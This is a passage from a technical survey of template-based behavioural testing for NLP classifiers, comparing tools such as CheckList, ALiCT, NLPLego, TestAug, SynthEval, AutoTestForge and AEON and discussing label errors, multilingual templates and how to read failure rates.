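where C(n,5) is the number of ways to choose five words from n. With one word hidden at a time, about 14% of the mask templates would hide "don't" or "like". RoBERTa may put the same word back, but it may also produce "I do think, given that I am from Brazil, that I like the flight", which is favourable. Xing and colleagues rely on a vote among five classifiers to catch such cases. Someone who builds a suite by hand can prevent them by never masking the words that carry the label.

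The gain from this widening seems modest. In Xing and colleagues' tests of a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, the model failed on a smaller share of the widened sentences than of the original template sentences, so the new words apparently added variety without making the test harder.

The full expansion also made the text worse. A quality classifier from NVIDIA rated 2.25% of the sentences as low quality when a language model had written the templates from descriptions by people. After all the expansion steps, that share rose to 47.34%. The steps include typos and deliberate attacks as well as masking, so it is unclear how much of the decline came from masking.

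### What bad fillers look like

The most damaging fillers are those that change the correct label. For "good" in "This is a good movie", the first five replacements from the CheckList software are "great", "horror", "bad", "terrible" and "cult". Only "great" keeps the label. "Bad" and "terrible" reverse it, and "horror" and "cult" turn an opinion into a description of the genre. If a tester used all five and labelled every sentence positive, a perfect classifier would fail at least the two reversed ones. Counting failures separately for each filler helps expose such labelling errors, because the failures cluster on particular words and the model's answers look right to a human reader.

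Suggestions near a negation need particular care. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, found that masked language models distinguish poorly between positive and negated sentences. The models tend to propose the same word for "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___", perhaps partly because the learned fact that robins are birds outweighs the "not". *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (2024) describes later tests that avoid this by stating everything relevant in a preceding sentence. Sensitivity to negation in those tests varied between models. A tester who masks the verb in "I didn't {mask} the flight" should therefore sort the suggestions by verb meaning, then work out the label of the whole sentence.

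Broken agreement, as in "I didn't enjoyed the food", is easier to see, but it still matters because a model could fail on either the negation or the bad grammar. The grammar around the gap also restricts which words the model suggests. *Unsupervised Lexical Substitution with Decontextualised Embeddings* (2022) reports that this influence can outweigh whether a word fits in meaning. For example, after "This is a", a masked model may be less likely to suggest "excellent" or "awful", which need "an". Writing `{a:mask}` in the CheckList software makes the article match the word.

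A ranking by probability also favours common words, so "liked" and "loved" come before "relished" and "adored". One sign of this problem is that the same dozen words head the list for every template. A suite of only these words is probably too easy, because the model under test has seen them many times in training. The 2022 work on lexical substitution compares numerical representations of word meanings instead of predicting the hidden word, and does particularly well on rare words. A simpler remedy is to read further down the list or take words from real customer messages. The suite by Ribeiro and colleagues includes less common words such as "abhor", "lousy" and "creepy".

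The last problem is a list that repeats one meaning. "Like", "enjoy", "appreciate" and "love" are close in meaning, so a classifier that handles one will probably handle them all. Repetition also changes the failure rate. A classifier that fails only on "recommend" and "welcome" fails on two of the eight verbs in the list by Xing and colleagues, or 25% of the cases. Adding three more synonyms of "like" would lower its failure rate to 18% without changing the classifier. If several words have nearly identical failure rates, one or two of them would probably be enough.

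### Languages with more inflection

English words change form relatively little, so a filler usually fits its slot as it stands. In French, "Julien est grand" (Julien is tall) becomes "Juliette est grande" for a woman. A template that combined every name with every adjective form would produce wrong sentences such as "Julien est grande". Hlavnova and Ruder (2023), in *Empowering Cross-lingual Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with Typological Features*, solve this with an extended notation:

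`{first_name} est {adj.<first_name.GENDER>}`

The part in angle brackets makes the program choose the form of the adjective that matches the gender of the name, so each entry in the adjective list is a small table of forms. The notation can express other kinds of agreement too. In Italian, the word for "the" before a masculine noun depends partly on how the noun begins, as in "il treno", "l'hotel" and "lo studente", so Hlavnova and Ruder record the type of beginning for each noun. A Slovak noun has one form after the number one, another after two, three or four, and a third after five or more.

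A slot that works in English may not work in another language. Swahili fuses the negation with the verb, so a tester can't put "not" in a separate slot. In Turkish, names take endings that depend on their sounds, so the same ending gives "Ahmet'in", "Ali'nin" and "Umut'un". Ruder, Constant and colleagues (2021) met such problems in *XTREME-R* when they had a small set of English templates and fill-in words translated into 49 languages. They told the translators to write a separate template wherever the gender of a fill-in word changed the rest of the sentence. The English material was about 550 words long, and the translation cost $4,360 in total, or roughly $89 per language.

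Listing every form of a word by hand is slow. Hlavnova and Ruder connected their tool to software that inflects words automatically in 55 languages, but its accuracy ranges from above 90% in many languages to 23% in Arabic. For their own experiments they listed all the forms by hand, and they say that writing the templates still requires a native speaker.

Masked language models help less with filling slots in Portuguese than in English. For the sentence "O João é um {mask}" (João is a ___), the CheckList software suggests "português", "poeta" and "brasileiro". These all fit a man, but "brasileiro" would be wrong for Maria, so the tester can't reuse the list for women's names. Ribeiro and colleagues say they can't vouch for the quality of suggestions in languages other than English.

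Translation can avoid some of this work. In *Multilingual CheckList*, Karthikeyan K, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) fill English templates, translate the finished sentences by machine, and recover templates from the translations. Their program looks for sentences that have the same words before and after a gap but different words inside it. It turns the differing words into a fill-in list, then searches for a small set of templates that covers all the sentences. One English template can become several in the new language, which is necessary when fillers of different genders need different sentences.

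They tested this in Hindi with six software developers, all native speakers. Two wrote templates from scratch, two translated the English ones, and two corrected the program's output. The sentiment results below are averages for each pair. The last column gives the failure rate of a multilingual classifier trained only on English film reviews.

| Method | Hindi templates | Minutes per template | Failure rate |
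|---|---|---|---|
| Written from scratch | 17 | 5.38 | 6.7% |
| Translated by hand | 44.5 | 2.07 | 16.5% |
| Extracted by program, then corrected | 86 | 1.77 | 19.7% |
| Extracted by program only | 105 | 0 | 19.3% |

Correcting took the least time per template but the most overall. Multiplying the columns gives about an hour and a half for each of the first two methods and two and a half hours for correction. Correction produced more templates, but they all come from the same 32 English templates and many differ only in grammar. Writing from scratch had the advantage that developers used Indian names, while the other methods kept the Western ones.

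The developers changed or deleted about a third of the extracted templates. Some errors came from the translation, such as "poor" in "the service is poor" being translated as the Hindi word "garib", which means short of money. Others came from the extraction. Given "New York is good", "New Delhi is good", "Las Vegas is good" and "Las Palmas is good", the program can't determine whether the correct output is one template with a list of cities or two templates beginning with "New" and "Las".

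Karthikeyan K and colleagues argue that uncorrected templates are good enough for an estimate when nobody is available to check them, since correction changed the Hindi failure rate by only 0.4 points. That figure is an average across capabilities, and the error for a single capability can be larger. In Gujarati, the failure rate on vocabulary tests fell from 39.12% to 29.09% after a native speaker corrected the templates. A tester who needs results for each capability should have the templates checked.

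### The cost of writing by hand

Bhatt and colleagues give the best account of how long English templates take to write. Their five writers produced sets for an offensive-content detector, and an hour's work gave five to seven templates covering one or two capabilities. At that pace, a set of 18 to 25 templates should take between two and a half and five hours, but the slowest writer took two full days, so the hourly figure is a poor guide for planning. The hourly figure works out to about nine to twelve minutes per template, compared with five and a half in the Hindi study. The Hindi writers may have been faster because they had example sentences for each capability, and because words for praising or criticising an airline are probably easier to think of than words for insults.

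The writers reported difficulty building word lists, which depended on their imagination and their knowledge of offensive language, and then finding sentences in which those words would work together. The subject was also difficult because people from different communities disagree about what is offensive, and every sentence a template produces reflects its writer's judgement.

Once written, each set of templates produced close to 50,000 examples for retraining the detector, including versions with typos. No template appeared in two sets, and fewer than 0.02% of the generated examples overlapped between any two sets. One writer's set is therefore a small sample of the templates that people could have written, and asking a second person for ten templates is likely to add more variety than asking the first for longer word lists.

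Bhatt and colleagues observe that people generally find it easier to check an example than to invent one. They suggest that software generate templates from a few examples and that people verify and label the results.

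## Generating sentence structures and templates automatically

Hand-written templates give a tester many test cases but few sentence structures. The 864 sentences from the template about Brazil all have the same grammar. Some templates vary even less. One test for duplicate-question detectors uses questions about whether "he would reject her" or "she would reject him" if a man and a woman were alone together, and only the two names change from case to case. Adding more names wouldn't show whether a model that passes has learned the construction or only this wording of it.

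Several tools now supply the sentence structures as well as the words that fill them. Some take sentences from existing text and alter them using grammatical rules, while others have a large language model write new sentences or whole templates.

### Measuring variety

Developers of these tools need a way to show that their test suites are more varied than hand-written ones. The usual measure is Self-BLEU, which derives from BLEU, a score for comparing a machine translation with human translations. BLEU counts how many short runs of words in a sentence also occur in a set of reference sentences:

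BLEU = BP × exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ)

Here pₙ is the share of the sentence's n-word runs that occur in the references, usually for n from 1 to 4. The weights wₙ add up to 1, and BP is a penalty for sentences shorter than the references. Self-BLEU scores each sentence in a suite against all the others this way and averages the scores. A high average means the sentences repeat one another.

The Brazil template has a Self-BLEU of 1, the highest possible score. Any run of up to four words in one of its sentences leaves out at least one slot, so another of the 864 sentences contains the same run. Every pₙ is therefore 1.

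Self-BLEU compares only words, so it rates "This film is awful" and "That movie was dreadful" as varied because they share no words, although they have the same structure and nearly the same meaning. Researchers therefore also count grammatical patterns. In *Automated Testing Linguistic Capabilities of NLP Models*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2024) count the different grammar rules needed to parse a suite. In *TestAug*, Yang, Haque and colleagues (2022) link each word in a sentence to the word it depends on and count the different chains of word classes. In "I love chicken", for example, "love" and "chicken" form the chain verb–noun.

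All these measures depend on sample size. Lee and colleagues report that the Self-BLEU of CheckList's sentiment tests is 0.89 in samples of 200 sentences and 0.99 in samples of 1,000. Nonsense can also score well, since a list of random words would have very little repetition. More variety is therefore useful only if the new sentences are still good test cases.

### ALiCT: rules applied to a corpus

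Lee and colleagues built ALiCT, a tool that finds its sentences in a labelled corpus. The tester describes each capability as a filter on the corpus and, where necessary, a rule that joins or replaces phrases. For the "but it wasn't" test, the filter selects every sentence labelled negative from the 11,855 film-review sentences in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The rule then takes each selected sentence and puts "I thought that" or "I agreed that" before it and one of two denials after it, which gives four test cases. The expected label is positive or neutral.

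The filter can use only properties that a program can check easily, such as length, label and word class. Checking for a property of meaning, such as whether a sentence takes back an earlier opinion, would require a language model, the kind of model the tests are meant to check. ALiCT avoids this circularity by using the joined phrases to add the meaning.

A second stage adds words to the sentences. The paper's example is "Or both.", a sentence from the corpus:

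1. The capability is short neutral sentences. The filter requires fewer than ten words, a neutral label, and no positive or negative adjectives or nouns. "Or both." passes.
2. A parser analyses the sentence with two grammar rules. FRAG → CC NP . means that the fragment consists of a conjunction ("or"), a noun phrase and a full stop. NP → DT means that the noun phrase consists of a determiner ("both").
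3. ALiCT compares these rules with a reference grammar taken from the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed *Wall Street Journal* text. It looks for longer rules that have the same left side and contain the same parts in the same order. For NP → DT it finds NP → DT NNS, a determiner followed by a plural noun.
4. It puts a mask where the extra part belongs, which gives "Or both {mask}."
5. BERT proposes six words for the mask. ALiCT keeps a word only if it is a plural noun, if the sentiment dictionary SentiWordNet rates it as neutral, and if the longer sentence still passes the filter. Two words remain, giving "Or both ways." and "Or both things."

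ALiCT never adds words inside a phrase that came from a joining rule, because an extra word in "but it wasn't" could undo the denial.

The resulting suites are far more varied than CheckList's by both measures. In samples of 1,000 sentiment cases, ALiCT had a Self-BLEU of 0.52, a little over half of CheckList's 0.99. In samples of up to 10,000, its sentences needed 2,722 different grammar rules, about 22 times as many as CheckList's 123. Lee and colleagues describe these results as gains of 190% and 2213%, but those figures appear to be the ratios 0.99/0.52 and 2,722/123 written as percentages.

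Almost all of this variety comes from the film critics' sentences. Before the second stage, ALiCT's sentences already had a Self-BLEU of 0.54 and needed 2,636 grammar rules. The second stage, which adds words, makes more difference to plain template sentences. On samples of CheckList's sentiment cases, it raised the number of rules from 21 to 36 and lowered Self-BLEU from 0.894 to 0.762.

Because ALiCT relies on a corpus, it also produces few cases for some capabilities. It found only 19 short neutral sentences and generated 51 more from them, while CheckList has 1,716. In contrast, ALiCT produced 533,575 cases for the rule that the author's opinion matters more than other people's.

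The joining rules cause more serious problems because they attach whole review sentences to fixed phrases without adjusting the grammar. One of the paper's examples is "I thought that The movie was bad but it didn't". To create a negated positive opinion with neutral words in between, the rule joins "I wouldn't say", an entire neutral sentence, a comma and an entire positive sentence. In CheckList's version, the neutral words are a short remark such as "given that I am from Brazil", and a reader can still tell what the negation applies to.

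One ALiCT rule is meant to check that the author's opinion outweighs other people's, but as printed it leaves out the other people's opinion. It joins "Some people think that", "but I think that" and one review sentence, so "It is always enthralling" becomes "Some people think that but I think that It is always enthralling." The author's opinion has nothing to outweigh, so the rule doesn't test the capability. This could explain why BERT failed 28% of ALiCT's cases for this capability but 44% of CheckList's.

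The difference was reversed on tests that deny a negative opinion at the end, where a RoBERTa classifier failed 21% of CheckList's cases and 99% of ALiCT's. Lee and colleagues take such results as evidence that ALiCT reveals more errors. But a sentence that ends "but it didn't" may have no clear right answer, so many of these failures are weak evidence of how the classifier handles negation.

Graduate students who checked 384 of the sentiment cases were less critical, rating the cases' relevance to the capability at 0.926 out of 1 on average and disagreeing with the expected label on 53. The researchers trace 30 of those disagreements to review sentences that were already ambiguous, 10 to cases that had become too long to follow, and 4 to bad grammar.

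### NLPLego: taking sentences apart

*Intergenerational Test Generation for Natural Language Processing Applications* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2023) presents NLPLego, a tool that also starts from existing sentences. It removes everything a sentence can do without, then puts the removed parts back one at a time, rather than attaching fixed phrases.

The removable parts are called adjuncts. Two parsers identify the candidates, which include adjectives, adverbs, prepositional phrases and subordinate clauses. A separate model, trained to shorten sentences, then marks each word as "keep" or "drop". If it marks more than half of the words in a candidate as "keep", the phrase stays in the core of the sentence. Otherwise, NLPLego treats the phrase as an adjunct. One of the paper's examples, a sentence about a fire in Jacksonville, comes apart as follows:

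- Core: "Downtown Jacksonville was ravaged by a fire."
- Adjunct at the start: "On May 3"
- Adjunct at the end: "that started as a kitchen fire"

The core and the two gaps form a template. NLPLego fills the gaps from left to right and saves the sentence after each step, so it produces the core, the core with the date, and the full sentence. It also varies the adjuncts by replacing a word with a WordNet synonym or a word predicted by a masked language model. If each adjunct had four versions, NLPLego would produce 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 sentences from the example. The fixed order limits the variety somewhat, because the tool never produces a sentence with the kitchen fire but without the date.

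These sentences need no manual labels because the tests compare a shorter version with a longer one. For sentiment, NLPLego first runs the classifier under test on the added phrase alone to get its label. It then runs a directional expectation test with the usual tolerance of 0.1. Adding a phrase labelled positive should not make the sentence more negative, and adding one labelled negative should not make it more positive. The classifier ERNIE 2.0 labelled both "A movie" and "tv" as positive, but for "A tv movie" the probability of "negative" rose by 0.828.

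The test therefore looks for contradictions between a classifier's judgements of the parts and of the whole. RoBERTa labelled "brave" as negative, yet adding the word to "It's a attempt" (ungrammatical because the adjective had been removed) raised the probability of "positive" by 0.990. The mistake was the label for "brave" alone. If a classifier misjudges both the phrase and the longer sentence in the same direction, NLPLego misses the error, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge. Negation also causes false alarms, such as when adding the positive word "good" to "It is not a film" correctly makes the sentence more negative.

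For question pairs, NLPLego expects the answer "different" whenever one question contains more detail than the other, as in "Why did Trump purge members?" and "Why did Trump purge members of his cabinet?" The judges, graduate students of English, agreed that the meanings differed in more than 90% of the reported failures they examined. But they were asked about meaning, and a website might reasonably send both questions in a pair to the same answer. Since every pair has the same expected answer, a model that always returns "not a duplicate" would pass the whole suite.

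The tool turned 1,821 film-review sentences into 96,609 sentiment tests. The judges found 95.3% of a sample of 400 sentences correct in grammar and meaning. Work on relations between a model's answers has since extended to general-purpose models, as in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025).

### TestAug: new sentences from a description

A language model can write sentences that no corpus contains. Yang and colleagues' TestAug uses a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, tuned to follow instructions. The tester gives GPT-3 a description of the test, such as "A negative sentiment sentence with negated positive word", followed by three cases drawn at random from CheckList's suite. Each case is in braces on its own line. Yang and colleagues found that this format discouraged long sentences that didn't resemble the examples. Given "No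 one enjoys that pilot" and two similar sentences, GPT-3 wrote "No one appreciates that air traffic controller."

Not every output fits its description. When asked for sentences in which the writer expects something bad but finds it neutral, GPT-3 wrote "This food isn't bad, but I wasn't expecting much." Two of the researchers therefore checked 30 to 50 outputs for each test. If at least 90% were valid, they used GPT-3's outputs unfiltered. For the other tests, they labelled more outputs until they had at least 100 valid and 100 invalid ones, then fine-tuned a RoBERTa classifier to recognise the invalid ones.

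The quality of GPT-3's output depended heavily on the test. All its sentences were valid for a negative question answered with "yes", but only 65.3% were valid for a negated positive word with neutral content in the middle. For question pairs that swap active and passive voice, 47.1% were valid. Four of the eleven sentiment tests and eleven of the fifteen similarity tests needed a classifier. The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 87% to 98%, so some invalid cases still get through.

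TestAug then turns the new sentences into templates. If a noun, verb or adjective from a seed sentence reappears in the new one, TestAug replaces it with the slot it originally came from. "No one appreciates that air traffic controller" thus becomes:

`No one {pos_verb_present}s that air traffic controller.`

The program doesn't check whether the other words in the list fit the new sentence. In one published example, "That customer service was not fun" becomes the template "That customer {air_noun} was not fun". If the list of airline nouns includes "seat", the template will produce "That customer seat was not fun."

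With 100 sentences from each test, TestAug's sentiment suite had a Self-BLEU of 0.634 and 480 different dependency chains, compared with 0.853 and 84 for CheckList's. On question pairs, TestAug had a Self-BLEU of 0.627 and 418 chains, compared with 0.775 and 117 for CheckList. These comparisons use equal numbers of sentences, so suite size doesn't explain TestAug's greater diversity. The scores can't be compared with ALiCT's, because Yang and colleagues measured all the tests together while Lee and colleagues took the median across capabilities. CheckList's Self-BLEU is 0.853 in the TestAug paper and 0.99 in the ALiCT paper.

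TestAug produced 1,441 new sentiment templates from 29 old ones, which Yang and colleagues say saves 98% of the manual effort. That figure is right only if a person would otherwise have written all 1,441, although many have only one or two slots and differ little from one another. It also excludes labelling, which took at least 200 labels for each test with a classifier, or at least 3,000 across the sentiment and similarity suites. In an experiment that retrained seven models on the test cases, removing the cases made from new templates improved the result for four models, while removing GPT-3's sentences improved it for only one. GPT-3's sentences therefore seem more useful than the templates made from them.

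### SynthEval: looking for disagreement

TestAug needs a description of each test, so it can't look for a weakness that nobody has thought of. SynthEval, by Zhao and colleagues, starts without descriptions and uses a language model to find sentences that a classifier may have misjudged.

For sentiment, the researchers took 100,000 sentences from film reviews and gave five words from each to LLaMA 2, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters. LLaMA 2 continued the text, and a program kept only the first sentence. The starting words matter because a model that writes without a prompt tends to repeat itself.

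The classifier under test and LLaMA 2 then label every generated sentence. LLaMA 2 receives four worked examples first. If c is the label that the classifier prefers for sentence x, the disagreement is

d(x) = |p_classifier(c) − p_LLaMA(c)|.

If the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.98 and LLaMA 2 gives it 0.20, the disagreement is 0.78. SynthEval sorts the sentences by this number and passes the top 10,000 to people.

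A large disagreement makes a sentence worth checking but doesn't prove that the classifier is wrong. LLaMA 2 labelled 93.0% of the standard film-review sentences correctly, hardly better than the classifiers it was checking, so some of the disagreements must be due to its own errors. The ranking also misses any mistake that the two models share. A stronger reference model would probably produce fewer false leads, but it could still share some of the classifier's mistakes.

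People then look for phrases that occur often among the top sentences, such as "was blown away", and read the sentences with the largest disagreements one by one. When they suspect a pattern, they write a simpler sentence that isolates it, replace some words with slots, and decide the right label. For example, "was blown away" became "I was blown away by this {noun}", which is positive. They then run the filled template on the classifier. This last step provides the evidence of a failure because the expected answer comes from a person rather than from LLaMA 2.

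Zhao and colleagues found 12 patterns for sentiment in this way, and eight for toxic language. Some of the patterns didn't fit a template. In one generated sentence, the decision to give Nicolas Cage the lead role "is a mystery", and a DistilBERT classifier labelled this as positive. The researchers saw many such failures on irony, but a tester can't produce hundreds of ironic cases by changing a noun, because irony depends too much on context. They had the same problem with similes in toxic language. A tester can still keep such sentences as individual test cases, but has to label each one by hand.

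### AutoTestForge: templates from a prompt

AutoTestForge, by Xing and colleagues, hands the writing of templates to a language model as well. The researchers tried GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. Their prompt has four parts:

- **Background:** the model's role as a linguist, the task, and a setting such as film reviews.
- **Definitions:** what the words "description", "template", "label", "pool" (the fill-in lists) and "example" mean.
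- **Guidance:** instructions to write natural sentences that expose defects and to keep to the required label.
- **Output format:** a structured file that a program can read.

Generating the templates takes two requests to the language model. In the first, the model writes six descriptions of sentence structures for one label, such as a positive sentence in which a negative question gets the answer "no". In the second, it writes three templates for each description, with fill-in lists, a label and a completed example. Two labels therefore give 2 × 6 × 3 = 36 templates. The prompt also includes an instruction to rate each template for fluency and return only those that score at least 9.5 out of 10. This may not remove many templates, because the model is rating its own work.

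The published prompt has two errors. The instruction is to write negative sentences that a classifier might wrongly take as negative, but the second "negative" should presumably be "positive". The sample template is meant to show how the lists fill the slots, but its completed sentence is "I hate everything", and "everything" is not in any of the lists. Anyone who reuses the prompt should correct both errors first.

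After CheckList fills the templates and RoBERTa varies some of the fixed words, AutoTestForge makes three separate sets of altered cases: one with related words, one with identity phrases and one with typos. The identity phrases go after the subject of the sentence. This works when the subject is "I", but Xing and colleagues don't explain what happens when it is "the flight".

The program then combines the three sets and applies adversarial attacks, which search for small edits that make a classifier change its label. One attack inserts, deletes, swaps or replaces letters, another replaces whole words, and the last does both. A classifier will naturally fail often on cases produced by such a search. Based on the vote among five checking models, the program also sends doubtful cases to GPT-3.5 for rewriting.

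When Claude 3 Opus wrote both the descriptions and the templates, NVIDIA's quality classifier rated 0.71% of the sentences as low quality, compared with 18.95% of CheckList's. Expansion raised Claude's share to 31.91%, and it also removed the advantage over CheckList for templates based on human descriptions. A tester who wants readable cases could therefore use the templates and skip most of the later steps, particularly the attacks.

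### What is left for a person to do

The tools leave different parts of the work to the tester, and this largely determines whether a tool can find a type of failure that nobody had listed.

| Tool | What a person does | What the software does | Can it find an unlisted type of failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALiCT | Writes a filter and joining phrases for each capability | Finds sentences, joins phrases, adds words | Only by chance |
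| NLPLego | Defines the expected relation for each task | Takes sentences apart, rebuilds and varies them | Yes, but a person has to find the pattern |
| TestAug | Supplies descriptions and seed cases, labels outputs | Writes sentences, filters them, makes templates | No |
| SynthEval | Reads ranked sentences, writes templates | Writes sentences and ranks them by disagreement | Yes, if the language model doesn't share it |
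| AutoTestForge | Writes the prompt | Writes descriptions and templates, expands and filters cases | Possibly |

The failures ALiCT finds by chance come from the words it adds. One classifier labelled "It is always enthralling" correctly but changed its label when ALiCT made the sentence "It is always beyond enthralling". None of the listed capabilities involves the word "beyond". Lee and colleagues discovered its influence by measuring how much each word contributed to the prediction. NLPLego can also find such failures by chance because it adds whatever phrases the original sentences contain, but it outputs a long list of failures without explaining what they have in common.

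AutoTestForge is harder to classify because the language model invents the descriptions. However, the prompt requires every description to involve at least one of five familiar capabilities, such as negation or the order of events, and its sample description closely follows one of CheckList's tests. Xing and colleagues report failure rates rather than new kinds of failure. They also found that human-written templates, once expanded, exposed more sentiment errors in large language models than generated templates did. They suggest that generated templates resemble text such models already handle well. A tester could remove the five capabilities from the prompt, but would then have to read the descriptions to see whether any were new.

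SynthEval is the best choice for finding unlisted failures because it starts from the behaviour of the classifier being tested. It also requires the most reading, although grouping the 10,000 top sentences by common phrases reduces the amount. Once a person has recognised a pattern, TestAug can write more sentences of the same kind from just a description and a few examples. AdaTest, a related tool, has people and a language model work together throughout the search.

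The times reported for these tools don't include all the work a tester would have to do. Lee and colleagues wrote each ALiCT specification in under three minutes, but they were adapting patterns from existing templates, and a tester with a new product would first have to work out the capabilities. Xing and colleagues say that adjusting their prompt takes minutes or less, compared with up to two days for a set of hand-written templates. That comparison leaves out the time a person would need to read the generated templates and check their labels.

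## Checking the test cases and reading a failure rate

A test program counts a failure whenever the model's answer differs from the expected one, so a correct answer counts as a failure if the expected answer is wrong. After checking the cases, a tester still has to work out how much evidence the failure rate provides, because even thousands of cases can provide very little.

### Failures that are the test's fault

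The simplest fault in a test case is a wrong label. In *How Emotionally Stable is ALBERT?*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2021) used a program to generate two sentiment tests but excluded both from their conclusions because some labels were wrong. One test negated unfavourable sentences and expected a favourable label, but negating a complaint can also produce a neutral sentence. The other inserted a negation into film-review sentences and expected the label to flip, but whether it flips depends on where the negation is inserted.

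A program that alters real text can also change its meaning while keeping the old label. *AEON* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a program replaced "frustrating" with "sparkling" in "Ultimately this is a frustrating patchwork". The label stayed "negative", so a classifier that correctly labels the new sentence "positive" fails the test. In a question about an iPhone that is "100% charged", another program replaced "charged" with "indicted", which is a synonym only in the legal sense.

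A change in a sentence's meaning can leave its sentiment label correct. "I watched the movie at home, it was nice" is as favourable as the same sentence with "at cinema", so a sentiment test can keep its label, but a similarity test that labels the pair "same meaning" would be wrong.

Unnatural text is harder to judge. One program in the study by Huang and colleagues turned a review about getting an oil change into a sentence beginning "My gone to work this weekend". A classifier that misclassifies this makes an error, but customers are unlikely to write anything like it. Bad grammar can also obscure the meaning, as when "worthy of our respect" became "costly of our respect". Typos are unnatural too, but customers make them, so a tester should keep deliberate typos as long as the sentence remains clear.

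Wrong labels distort the results of good models the most. Suppose a suite has two possible labels, a share w of its cases have the wrong one, and the model's true error rate is f on both kinds of case. The measured failure rate is then

r = f(1 − w) + (1 − f)w.

The first term counts real errors on correctly labelled cases, and the second counts right answers that the suite marks as failures. With 5% of the labels wrong, the results for a weak and a strong model would be:

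| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 30% | 2% |
| Measured failure rate | 32.0% | 6.8% |
| Share of failures in which the model was right | 11% | 72% |

The weak model's measured failure rate is nearly correct, while the strong model's is more than three times the true rate. A tester who has estimated w by reading a sample can correct the measured rate with f = (r − w)/(1 − 2w).

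### A doubtful label in CheckList

Ribeiro and colleagues' table of sentiment results includes the example "Do I think that airline was exceptional? Yes." with the label "negative". The label should be "positive", because the answer "Yes" makes the example praise. The next example, about "an awkward customer service", is correctly labeled "negative".

The failure rates suggest a misprint in the table rather than an error in the test. BERT failed 3.6% of the cases and RoBERTa failed 3.0%. If the suite labelled every favourable sentence of this form as negative, a model that classified their sentiment correctly would fail them all, so the rates could be this low only if such sentences were rare or both models misclassified them. In the test of "lying to" pairs, where the answer key was wrong for every case, RoBERTa's failure rate was 100%. Readers can check the airline sentence in the suite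 released by Ribeiro and colleagues, where the prediction files use 0 for negative and 2 for positive.

### How many reported errors are real?

Huang and colleagues had people check test cases that four programs made by altering real text. Three of the programs were adversarial attacks, and the fourth used CheckList's functions for changing names, places and contractions. Each program altered 400 texts from each of five datasets, including film reviews, restaurant reviews and Quora questions. BERT classifiers failed 3,262 of the resulting 8,000 cases, or 40.8%.

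The researchers then drew 100 failures at random from each dataset. Three people judged each case, answering the original task themselves and rating from 1 to 5 how natural the text was and how well it kept its original meaning. If the label chosen by most of the judges differed from the expected one, the case counted as a false alarm. The results for the 500 failures were:

- 44% were false alarms.
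- 71% had not kept their meaning.
- 57% were unnatural.
- 15% were natural and had kept their meaning.

The paper's abstract describes the 44% as a share of all generated test cases, but the judges saw only failures. False alarms are more common among failures than among all cases, because a competent classifier tends to disagree with a wrong label. The paper also states that only 1,435 of the 8,000 cases revealed real errors, but that number is 44% of the 3,262 failures, so it is the estimated number of false alarms. The estimate for real errors is 1,827, which lowers the failure rate from 40.8% to about 23%. This estimate is rough, because the five datasets may not have contributed equally to the failures. Nobody checked the 4,738 passes, and in some of them a wrong answer may have matched a wrong label.

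These figures don't apply directly to filled templates, because the attacks search for changes that make a classifier switch its answer, and changing the meaning is an easy way to do that. The study also doesn't give a separate false-alarm rate for CheckList's functions, which are much gentler.

### Scoring meaning and naturalness by program

Because manual checking is slow, Huang and colleagues built AEON, which gives each altered text a score for meaning and another for naturalness. The meaning score comes from a language model that represents each word in its context as a list of numbers, or vector. The program measures how alike two vectors a and b are by their cosine similarity, a·b/(‖a‖‖b‖), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. It works as follows:

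1. Find the positions where the original and the altered text differ.
2. At each position, take the changed word with its neighbours and compare this patch with the same patch in the original.
3. Compare the two texts as a whole.
4. Combine the results as 0.1 × the lowest patch similarity + 0.2 × the average patch similarity + 0.7 × the similarity of the whole texts.

Comparing patches keeps the effect of a single changed word from being averaged out in a long text. The neighbouring words help the program tell whether "charged" describes a phone or a suspect.

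To score naturalness, the program hides each word in turn and looks up the probability that BERT gives to the original word. The score is 0.6 × the lowest probability + 0.4 × the average, so one very improbable word can lower the score of an otherwise ordinary sentence.

In one example, an attack changed "powerful" to "terrible" in a favourable film review. The altered sentence scored 0.22 for naturalness, just above the threshold of 0.21, because it is good English. Its meaning score was 0.58, far below the threshold of 0.87 for sentiment, so AEON rejected it.

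Filtering with both scores reduced the share of failures that were false alarms, caused by faulty test cases, from 44% to 26.2%. The researchers seem to have set the thresholds on the same 500 cases. If so, the filter would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

AEON works better for sentiment than for similarity. A common measure of such a filter is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen good case above a randomly chosen bad one; guessing would give 50%. When AEON judged whether the altered text kept its meaning, this chance was 82% on film reviews and 84% on restaurant reviews, but only 63% on Quora questions. A cruder method, which counts the units in the classifier that the altered text newly activates, reached 76% on Quora.

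The meaning score needs an original text for comparison, so it can't check a sentence built from a template. The naturalness score can, but it should be used before any step that adds typos. A tester still has to read filled templates to check their labels. Template errors affect whole groups of sentences, so a tester can find an unsuitable verb by reading just one sentence from the group.

A useful routine is to read at least one sentence for each filler, then a random sample of failures and a smaller sample of passes. The sample of failures can miss false alarms. If 10% of all failures were false alarms, a random sample of 30 would contain none about 4% of the time.

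### Five thousand cases from ten templates

Suppose a suite has ten templates with 500 cases each, and a model fails 40% of the 5,000 cases. The 95% margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points if the cases are independent, but these aren't, because cases from one template share their grammar and most of their words. A classifier that misreads "I can't say, given that I am from Brazil, that I like the flight" will probably misread the same sentence about the seat, so the second result adds little information.

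Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this problem, which they meet when they interview many people from the same few villages. It converts the number of cases into an effective size:

effective size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of cases, m is the number per template, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two cases from the same template. If ρ is 0, the cases are independent and the effective size is n. If ρ is 1, the cases in each template either all pass or all fail, and the effective size is the number of templates.

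With ρ = 0.8, the suite of 5,000 cases has an effective size of

5,000 / (1 + 499 × 0.8) = 5,000 / 400.2 ≈ 12.5.

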